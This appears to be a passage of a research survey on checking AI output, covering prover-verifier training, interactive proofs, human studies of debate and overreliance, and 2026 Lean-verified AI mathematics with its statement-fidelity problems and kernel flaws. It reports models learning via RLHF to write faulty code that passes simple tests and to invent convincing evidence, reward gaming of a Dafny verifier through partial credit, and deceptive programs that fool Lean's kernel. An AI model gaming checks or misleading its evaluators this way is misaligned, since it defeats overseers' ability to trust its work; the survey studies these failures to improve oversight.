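| Imitating proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to give proofs lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The larger drawback is for users who accept only proved answers. When the model is trained by simple imitation, they would have to reject more than a third of its answers, even though nearly all of the rejected answers are correct. Including intermediate steps in the training examples reduces that share to 4 percent.

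A computer can find greatest common divisors almost instantly without a language model, so the experiment is valuable for its method. The method needs a separate verifier for each task, and Amit and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task. They suggest that a single model could learn to satisfy many verifiers.

Reinforcement learning from automatic checks has since become standard. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls it the dominant recipe for the later stages of training. But much of this training only compares the model's final answer with an answer key. Users with a new question have no key, and the model has not learned to give them a proof instead. Kirchner's correctness-only model was trained this way, and its solutions became unreadable.

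Even a fixed verifier checks only what its designer has written down. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports on a model that learned to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model's reward rose quickly over about 200,000 calls to the verifier, but programs could earn partial credit without passing verification, so the increase didn't show that the model had become better at the original tasks. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* adds a separate audit of the submitted work, and this audit can overrule the verifier.

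### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the games of Anil and Kirchner, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier learn to question the prover over several rounds, a setup they call a *neural interactive proof*. In theory, the verifier can then check every problem in PSPACE, not only those with short certificates. They also showed that equilibria in Anil's game may no longer correspond to valid proof procedures once the restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed.

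Their own version restores the link by having the verifier minimise its *worst-case* error. A verifier that is right on 99 percent of programs has a low average error, but if a prover can always fool it about one particular program, its worst-case error is 100 percent. Ordinary training lowers the average error. Hammond and Adam-Day describe methods to reduce the worst-case error, but their experiments don't use the more advanced methods.

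The first experiment tested small networks on judging whether two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic. A verifier that could question one prover learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, while the one-message game and debate brought no improvement. The task suits questioning because the verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask for the matching point in the other. Questioning helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the problem alone.

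The second test was closer to practical work. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program did what its description said. GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug into half the programs, typically changing about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the best methods improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11 percent over a verifier trained alone. In these methods, the verifier questioned either one prover or two provers that could not communicate with each other.

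Part of that gain came from a weak comparison. The verifier trained alone had learned to reject too many programs, because its training kept only the cases it had judged correctly. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by sometimes substituting the true answer for its guess, it became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive methods changed little. The correction also improved the worst-case performance of all the interactive methods, which the researchers measured by how often the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts at the same program. Debate did particularly well on this measure.

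Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these methods don't guarantee safety in their current form. They add that the training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the model might use the same skill to mislead people.

### Stronger models and harder questions

Later studies have used harder problems, but several measure models that nobody trained to be checkable. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models answering questions from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission tests. They showed two much weaker models longer and longer portions of each correct trace and recorded how often those models could then finish the problem.

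More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, at 81 percent, but ranked 11th for how much its traces helped the weak models. Trace length didn't explain the pattern. The weak models also weren't simply copying answers that appeared early in a trace, since the ranking stayed similar when the researchers removed the portions containing the answer.

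The models differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't establish that accuracy makes reasoning harder to follow. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a model can do well on both. But its traces were long and repetitive, which may suit a small model better than a person who has 45 seconds to read them.

Training on verifiable answers does not reliably make a model's reasoning more transparent. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind its answer. The written reasoning sometimes became more informative early in such training, but the effect depended heavily on the training data, and a model could become better at reasoning without becoming more transparent.

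Weak verifiers have their own problems on harder questions. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model that answered 54 when the correct answer was 48. A verifier without special training marked the solution incorrect, but its written comments endorsed the model's logic. A person who saw only the verdict would have thought the check had worked, but the comments would not have helped the model find its error.

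Helping a weak model finish a problem is also different from helping it find a mistake. Roytburg and colleagues found that in mathematics and logic, the traces that helped weak models most also tended to be easier for weak monitors to verify. The relationship was weaker for questions that depend on facts, where a monitor can follow every step of an argument about a chemical reaction, for example, and still not know whether the reaction happens.

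## Experiments on how people check AI arguments

Someone who accepts an AI system's argument may have checked it or only been persuaded by it. Researchers can tell the difference by including wrong answers and measuring the share that people accept, which is a rough human counterpart of a verifier's soundness error. In a study by Kirchner and colleagues, raters with 45 seconds per solution became better at judging a model's solutions after the model had learned to make them legible. Developers more often train models to win people's approval, which can make people worse at judging the models' answers.

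### Training for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people, or an automatic stand-in for them, rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one experiment, 35 experienced readers saw a model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In another, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. No participant knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

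| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Imitation of people's judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Imitation of general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, against 540) and ran slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. But the model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the three to five simple tests a student was likely to try. Its code was also harder to read, so the students relied more on those tests. In the reading task, the model invented more convincing evidence and made fewer of the contradictions that had revealed its wrong answers.

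Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how much of this would happen in ordinary training. They found that Wen's code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the reading questions could not be answered from what remained. The code also gave the program that assigned the reward none of the story. Training under these conditions could make a model's answers sound right but had little chance of making them correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, a newer model and the general reward, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, Wen's team says that such cuts are common in practice and that it withheld the story from the reward program to imitate people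 with no time to check.

Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human study or the other two kinds of training. The table is still good evidence that people miss errors in answers a model has learned to make convincing. It is much weaker evidence about how often normal RLHF produces such answers, though the critics agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Danry and colleagues measured how much a deceptive explanation adds to the effect of a verdict alone. Their 589 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw a verdict from an AI system, with or without reasons written by GPT-3. A verdict of "true" alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. A verdict of "false" alone lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it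 by another 0.72.

Explanations for false headlines were less effective when the reasons, even if true, would not have supported the verdict. Belief was 0.35 points lower with these explanations than with logically valid ones, about as much as explanations had added on average. Participants seem to have noticed some bad inferences, but they had no way to check the premises from the explanation alone. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, more easily misled about false headlines. GPT-3 is long out of date, but most of the newer models in Costello and colleagues' experiments could also argue persuasively for or against conspiracy theories.

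### Explanations that increase trust

Many earlier studies used explanations that showed which parts of the input had influenced an AI system's answer, in the hope that people would notice when the system relied on the wrong things. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. The AI systems were about as accurate as people working alone, so people and AI systems had a reasonable chance of correcting each other's mistakes.

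Some participants saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short written argument about the law-school question. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI was right 84 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for those who also saw highlights for that answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

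The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law-school questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For example, highlighting the favourable opening of a review could lead someone to miss its negative ending. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes in them. Bansal and colleagues also showed people the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. They still had to work out the right answer themselves to benefit from doubting the AI.

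Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. A highlighted word can accurately show why a program classified a review as positive without showing that the review is positive. By contrast, if an AI system says that a maze has a way out and draws the route, anyone can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare the route to a certificate in computer science. If the route does cross a wall, the maze may still have a way out.

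Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five cases that allowed verification. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results had been published.

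One of the five favourable results comes from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people questioned a language model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a different part of that study, on factual knowledge. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent benefit arose because people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, without anyone checking an argument.

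### Making the check cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes to vary how hard the task was and how hard the explanation was to check. Participants had to pick which of four exits led out of each maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw its route, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

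In the first study, with 340 participants, highlighting the route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. In a large maze, following the highlighted route is far easier than searching for the exit, but in a small maze it saves almost no effort.

The format also mattered. Another group received the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". A computer could check it about as easily as the highlighted line, since both describe the same path, but a person has to match each word to a square on the maze. People with the written directions accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. A justification can therefore be checkable in principle without affecting what people accept.

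Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found a similar effect of format with arithmetic word problems. They randomly assigned each of 125 participants to one format. Each participant reviewed ten AI-written solutions, said whether each was correct and, if not, identified the faulty step.

| Format | Errors detected | Average time |
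|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown one step at a time, with coloured quantities | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Diagram linking each quantity to the next | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

Participants missed 26.5 percent of errors in plain text and 14.4 percent with the diagram, and they worked faster with the diagram. However, the solutions had only four to seven steps and came from a prepared collection in which 450 of 500 were faulty. People may check less carefully when errors are rare. No one had trained a model to hide its errors in the diagram, the way Wen's model had learned to hide them from simple tests.

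### Debate before human and model judges

AI debate could also make checking easier by giving each debater a reason to point out the other's errors. Many early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, usually a story that only they could read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) found that, under these conditions, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them further. It also tested *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. More capable advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

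Debate has been less useful when the judge has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning than when the judge hasn't read the story and may need only one fact from it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this earlier work. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

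More recent experiments with people have been fairly encouraging. According to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose by 6.9 percent after a debate and fell by 1.3 percent after consultancy. Language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5 percent accurate after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges.

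Carro and colleagues used a current model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters and gave each three turns of up to 100 words. They collected judgments from 507 people. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

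| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| People, debate and a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |

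Debate corrected many mistaken judges, but they were still right only 57.6 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers, so a judge's choice was only weak evidence that an answer was correct. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the improvement there could easily be due to chance.

These judges differed from the debaters in both knowledge and ability, so the experiment can't show which of the two differences the debates helped to overcome. The debates also differed from those in the theorems, which narrow a dispute to one step that the judge can check. Here the judges decided which of two competing arguments was more convincing, with no source text to check them against. The model judges started at about 85 percent accuracy, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. Their results were mixed, and adding more of them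 to a panel didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it would be in practice, because an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a poor stand-in for an AI system that is usually right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing debate with an adviser that does not have to defend a false answer. Recchia and colleagues did something similar with 192 people and questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model.

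Seeing both sides made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. If a model is right three times as often as it is wrong, and people catch an extra 6 percent of its wrong answers but reject an extra 2 percent of its right ones, their overall accuracy stays the same. That could still be a good trade where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

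### Whether people run the check

Outside experiments, people can choose whether to check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking its output, about three-quarters said they checked it at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. The survey can't show how often they actually check or how many errors they find.

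Looking something up can also make people too confident. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on what to look for. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. Someone who follows a false route through a maze will hit a wall, but someone searching online may not find anything that exposes a false claim, and may stop at the first page that seems to agree.

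Money affects how carefully people check. In another of Vasconcelos and colleagues' studies, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions for the larger bonus. The larger bonus makes more checking worthwhile. As a rough calculation, suppose the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time and a check always leads to the right exit. Checking then earns an average of 0.2 cents with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one. At the researchers' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, the small bonus justifies 0.6 seconds of checking and the large one 30 seconds. If the AI were wrong only 1 percent of the time, even the 50-cent bonus would justify just 1.5 seconds. People therefore have less reason to check as AI systems improve, unless the remaining mistakes become more serious.

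Designers can also make people stop and think, for instance by delaying the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research in which such measures led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones. Another option is to divide a long argument among several people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable.

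Expertise should help, but these studies show little about how much. The students in Wen's study could all program, yet they accepted nearly half of the faulty programs that the model wrote after RLHF. Wen and colleagues did not compare them with more or less skilled evaluators, or give anyone more than ten minutes.

The lowest overreliance in any of the maze studies came from a display that turned the rest of the AI's route blue once it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong suggestions on average. The study was small and exploratory, but the result is easy to understand, because a program had already found the error and people only had to notice the colour. A program can do this for a maze because it has an exact map of the walls.

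## What machine-checked proofs settled in mathematics

A program can check a mathematical proof if the theorem and its proof are written in a formal language. In 2026, AI systems produced new mathematics faster than people could read it, and many of the results came with proofs in one such language, Lean. These results are the largest test so far of using formal proofs to check systems that people can't keep up with.

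A few of the results needed no special software to check. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a function short enough to fit into one social media post, as Monash Lens reports in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The conjecture implies that if a function built from polynomials has the same non-zero Jacobian determinant everywhere, it never sends two points to the same place. The determinant measures how much the function stretches space near each point. Alpöge's function has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends several points to the same place. Anyone who can do the algebra can confirm this. Other proofs that year ran to more than a hundred pages or to millions of lines of code.

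### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant. A Lean file contains a statement, the definitions it relies on, and a proof. To show that 8051 is composite, a user could state that there are whole numbers *a* and *b*, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051. The proof would supply 83 and 97 and show that they meet these conditions.

In a longer proof, every step must follow from the rules of logic, from an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) or from a theorem that already has a formal proof. Many such theorems are in Mathlib, a library that Lean's users have written and reviewed together. Writing out every step by hand would take far too long, so people have other programs, including AI systems, fill in steps. Nobody has to trust those programs, because a small core of Lean called the kernel checks each inference in the finished proof.

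An author can get around the kernel without finding any fault in it. Lean lets authors mark unfinished steps with the word "sorry" and add their own axioms. Someone who adds the axiom that 8053, a prime number, is composite can then "prove" in one line that it is. Reviewers therefore search for unfinished steps and have Lean list every axiom a proof depends on. Most mathematics needs only three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

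*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean Language Reference, classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. It recommends checking them with comparator, a program that confirms that a submitted proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate file. Users can also recheck the proof with independently written kernels. But none of these programs can check whether the statement is the one the user meant to prove.

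### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Statement fidelity is whether a formal statement means the same thing as the informal question it translates. In the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of how it can fail. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a Lean version that covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but the kernel should reject any attempted proof.

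This mistake is fairly harmless to someone trying to prove the theorem, because they will fail and look for the reason, but it is more dangerous in a disproof. An AI system asked to settle the statement could submit three zeros, and the kernel would correctly confirm that the statement is false. Someone who hadn't noticed the zeros could then announce a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

A formal statement can also be too weak. If a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only exponents divisible by 4, an argument Fermat found would be enough to prove it, and a valid certificate would not establish the full theorem.

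Careful mathematicians make such mistakes too. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe one from the Flyspeck project, which formally proved that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. The intended statement was that the density inside a ball of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, with the same constant *c* for every arrangement. One version let *c* depend on the arrangement. The two versions differ as "someone is everybody's mother" differs from "everybody has a mother".

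Collections of formal problems contain many errors of this kind. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026) mentions an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings. They included theorems with no real content and statements with counterexamples, and all of them had passed Lean's checks.

### The releases of August and October

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. The proofs had no unfinished steps and used only the three standard axioms. OpenAI put the statements in separate files so that people could read them without the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, so a person checking that the statements matched the claimed results had to read only about 0.26 percent of the code.

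But that small fraction was hard to read. The statement files contained 218 definitions of their own, even where Mathlib already had ones that many people had checked. A result on the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, had 40, including its own version of NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates. If that definition were wrong, the theorem could be valid but have no bearing on cryptography. A result in group theory needed only three local definitions. OpenAI's records described the whole collection as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI systems did the recorded review.

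On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more papers. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to mathematician Benjamin Friedman's Proofs and Prompts essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Buzzard's Xena post describes what Lean code came with the papers.

| October papers | Number |
|---|---|
| All papers | 722 |
| Papers with Lean code | about 290 |
| Papers whose Lean code states the main theorem | about 252 |
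| Papers withdrawn by 12 November, all without Lean code | 3 |

In the other 38 or so papers with Lean code, the code covered only a lesser result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

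The way Lean's kernel works is a much better reason to trust the checked results than the fact that all three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. About 60 percent of the papers had none, so three picked at random would all lack it 21 percent of the time. All three were also withdrawn because of a sign error, and if it was the same error, they amount to a single case.

A strict rule that accepted only papers whose main theorem appears in Lean would keep about 252 of the 722, or 35 percent. It would exclude the three papers known to be wrong, along with about 467 others in which nobody had reported a fatal error. Buzzard notes that even for many of the 252, nobody had yet systematically confirmed that the statements were right and that the code compiled, though he had no reason to expect problems.

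The gap between what a paper claims and what Lean has checked also matters for more recent results. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. OpenAI disproved it in papers dated 4 December. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but readers have to rely on the written arguments for that.

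### The unit-distance and Connes counterexamples

Kallel and El Louadi compare two of OpenAI's results to show why a certificate may not be enough. In May, a model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected grids to be close to the best arrangement, but the model found arrangements that do better by a power of *n*. According to OpenAI, the model replaced the numbers behind the grid construction with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries.

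On the day of the announcement, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin published a shorter version of the proof, which they had verified themselves. They also traced its main ideas to earlier work, and within weeks the result was part of the mathematical literature.

One of the August results was a counterexample to a conjecture that Alain Connes proposed in the early 1980s. A group is a collection of elements with a rule for combining them. Each group has an associated algebra, and different groups can have the same one. For example, the numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a group under binary addition if carries out of the left-hand column are dropped. In this group, 01 + 01 = 10. If nothing is carried at all, 01 + 01 = 00, and the same numbers form a different group with the same algebra. Connes conjectured that different groups can't have the same algebra if they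 meet two conditions, ICC and Kazhdan's property (T), which rule out small examples like this one.

OpenAI's counterexample uses infinite groups that differ in a similar way. Zhou (2026) explains in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* that one group has elements that reach zero only when four copies are added together, like 01 when people carry digits, and the other has none.

Within a day or so, J. L. Nielsen published a critique that traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups met neither condition. 梦晨 reported that Nielsen had also written the objections in Lean and that this code compiled, so both sides had code that Lean accepted. A mathematician at OpenAI rejected the critique, and other readers found an apparent error in its group theory. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi still considered the dispute unresolved. They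 thought this was because no qualified specialist had publicly read the 223-line formal statement and explained what it meant.

Their comparison is a little unfair to the August case. The five mathematicians probably saw the unit-distance proof before the announcement, since their paper came out the same day. Part of the August dispute also had a simpler answer than Kallel and El Louadi suggest. They say the formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. The theorem is that suitable groups exist, so if the kernel works correctly, it has confirmed that the groups in the proof meet this condition. At most, an objection about ICC could show that OpenAI's written explanation described different groups.

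The other definitions still needed an expert. For example, Kallel and El Louadi point out that the statement defines property (T) using only spaces up to a certain level in Lean's hierarchy of types. This restriction doesn't matter for a countable group, because any failure of property (T) already shows up in a space small enough for the definition to cover, though it could matter in general.

The conjecture is now known to be false whichever side was right about OpenAI's groups. Zhou built a different pair of counterexample groups with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a draft by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. In September, *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the August results and found no confirmed error in any main theorem. Only one assessment covered the Connes result, and it was favourable.

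OpenAI's theorem is stronger than Zhou's because it gives infinitely many different groups with the same algebra. Sienicki and Sienicki found no independent reproduction of OpenAI's result. The mathematical encyclopedia MathWorld includes it, but an entry there doesn't show that anyone has checked the proof again.

### Can a formal check establish what a statement means?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program could ever settle statement fidelity. They base this on a 1988 paper by James Fetzer, who argued that formal verification cannot show that a formal object matches the real thing it represents. For a program to confirm that a formal statement S matches an informal question Q, someone must first write a formal version of Q, called S′, for the program to compare with S. Someone must then confirm that S′ matches Q, which is the original problem again. The process can end only when a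 person judges that some formal statement has the right meaning.

That conclusion seems correct, but the last judgment, which a person must make, can be very easy. Few people would hesitate to judge that "*a* × *b* = 8051, with *a* and *b* greater than 1" means that 8051 is composite. Formal proofs didn't create this problem, since anyone who reads an ordinary proof also has to judge whether the theorem answers the original question.

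Formal proofs can also make the judgment easier. If a file has its own definition of NP, someone can prove in Lean that this definition is equivalent to one experts have already studied. The experts then need to judge only the familiar definition. Reviewers can test definitions on known cases too. Trying *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 would have exposed the mistake in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. These tests cannot prove that a statement is faithful, but a wrong statement is less likely to pass many of them.

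Long definitions are still hard to check. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He says the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

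A valid proof of the classification of finite simple groups rules out some errors in the definitions it relies on. If the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described another, a group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. But if a definition were so broad that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and very easy to prove. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might use such a definition.

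A proof is therefore stronger evidence that its statement is right if the prover couldn't adjust the statement during the proof. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a workflow in which two reviewers other than the author approve each statement, which then stays fixed while the proof is written. Sumcheck likewise makes the prover commit first. In Tau Ceti, the AI-written library that contains Axiom's statement, new definitions start out untrusted and gain trust as reviewers try to find faults and other results build on them.

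AI systems can help review formal statements, but people need to know who reviewed them. Palomar, a public registry of Lean proofs, adds an AI review of whether each formal statement fairly represents the informal one, and states in its policy that this is not an expert review. Kallel and El Louadi propose that journals treat checking the formal statement as a separate job from refereeing the proof, and name the person who did it.

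### A formal proof that departs from the written one

On 8 September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It showed that a smooth flow driven by a smooth force can break down in finite time. The release consisted of a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that the Lean proof didn't always follow the manuscript.

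An AI model can correct an error in a proof while formalizing it, so a valid formal proof does not show that the original proof was right. In one example, the AI model GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof that the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and was asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because this product is −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof.

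In the Navier–Stokes proof, the manuscript bounds the size of a solution and its first *m* derivatives (rates of change) using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method.

Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the manuscript is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. The functions in the first estimate have derivatives of every order, so the estimate is still usable if it requires one more derivative. If the Lean statement of the main theorem is faithful, any valid proof of it establishes the theorem.

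The warning matters to mathematicians who need the manuscript's stronger estimate for another problem, because they can't cite the Lean proof in support of it. The manuscript also may not explain why the Lean proof works.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for every input. But people can still prove that many particular programs stop, and confirm that many particular translations are faithful. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) offers a procedure for such checks that allows the verdict "undecided". It also treats a changed statement as more serious than a changed proof, because a changed statement would mislead readers about which question the result answers.

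### Errors in the checker

The guarantee also depends on the kernel, and in 2026 researchers found several flaws in Lean's. Any such flaw can be serious because a contradiction logically implies every statement, so someone who can get one false statement accepted can get any statement accepted.

The first flaw became known in July. According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a deliberately deceptive program could get the kernel to accept any theorem, even when people checked the proof with comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have this flaw. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel flaw, showed that one submission could exploit both it and an unrelated flaw in nanoda. Lean's developers fixed the kernel on 28 July, and a new version of nanoda fixed the other flaw.

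In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three more problems, two in the kernel and one in the software that runs it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them by having AI models search for weaknesses. All three required specially constructed input, so mathematicians checking their own work were very unlikely to run into them. The independent checker Nanoda caught the known attacks on one problem but had another itself. The third did not affect checkers built without Lean's runtime.

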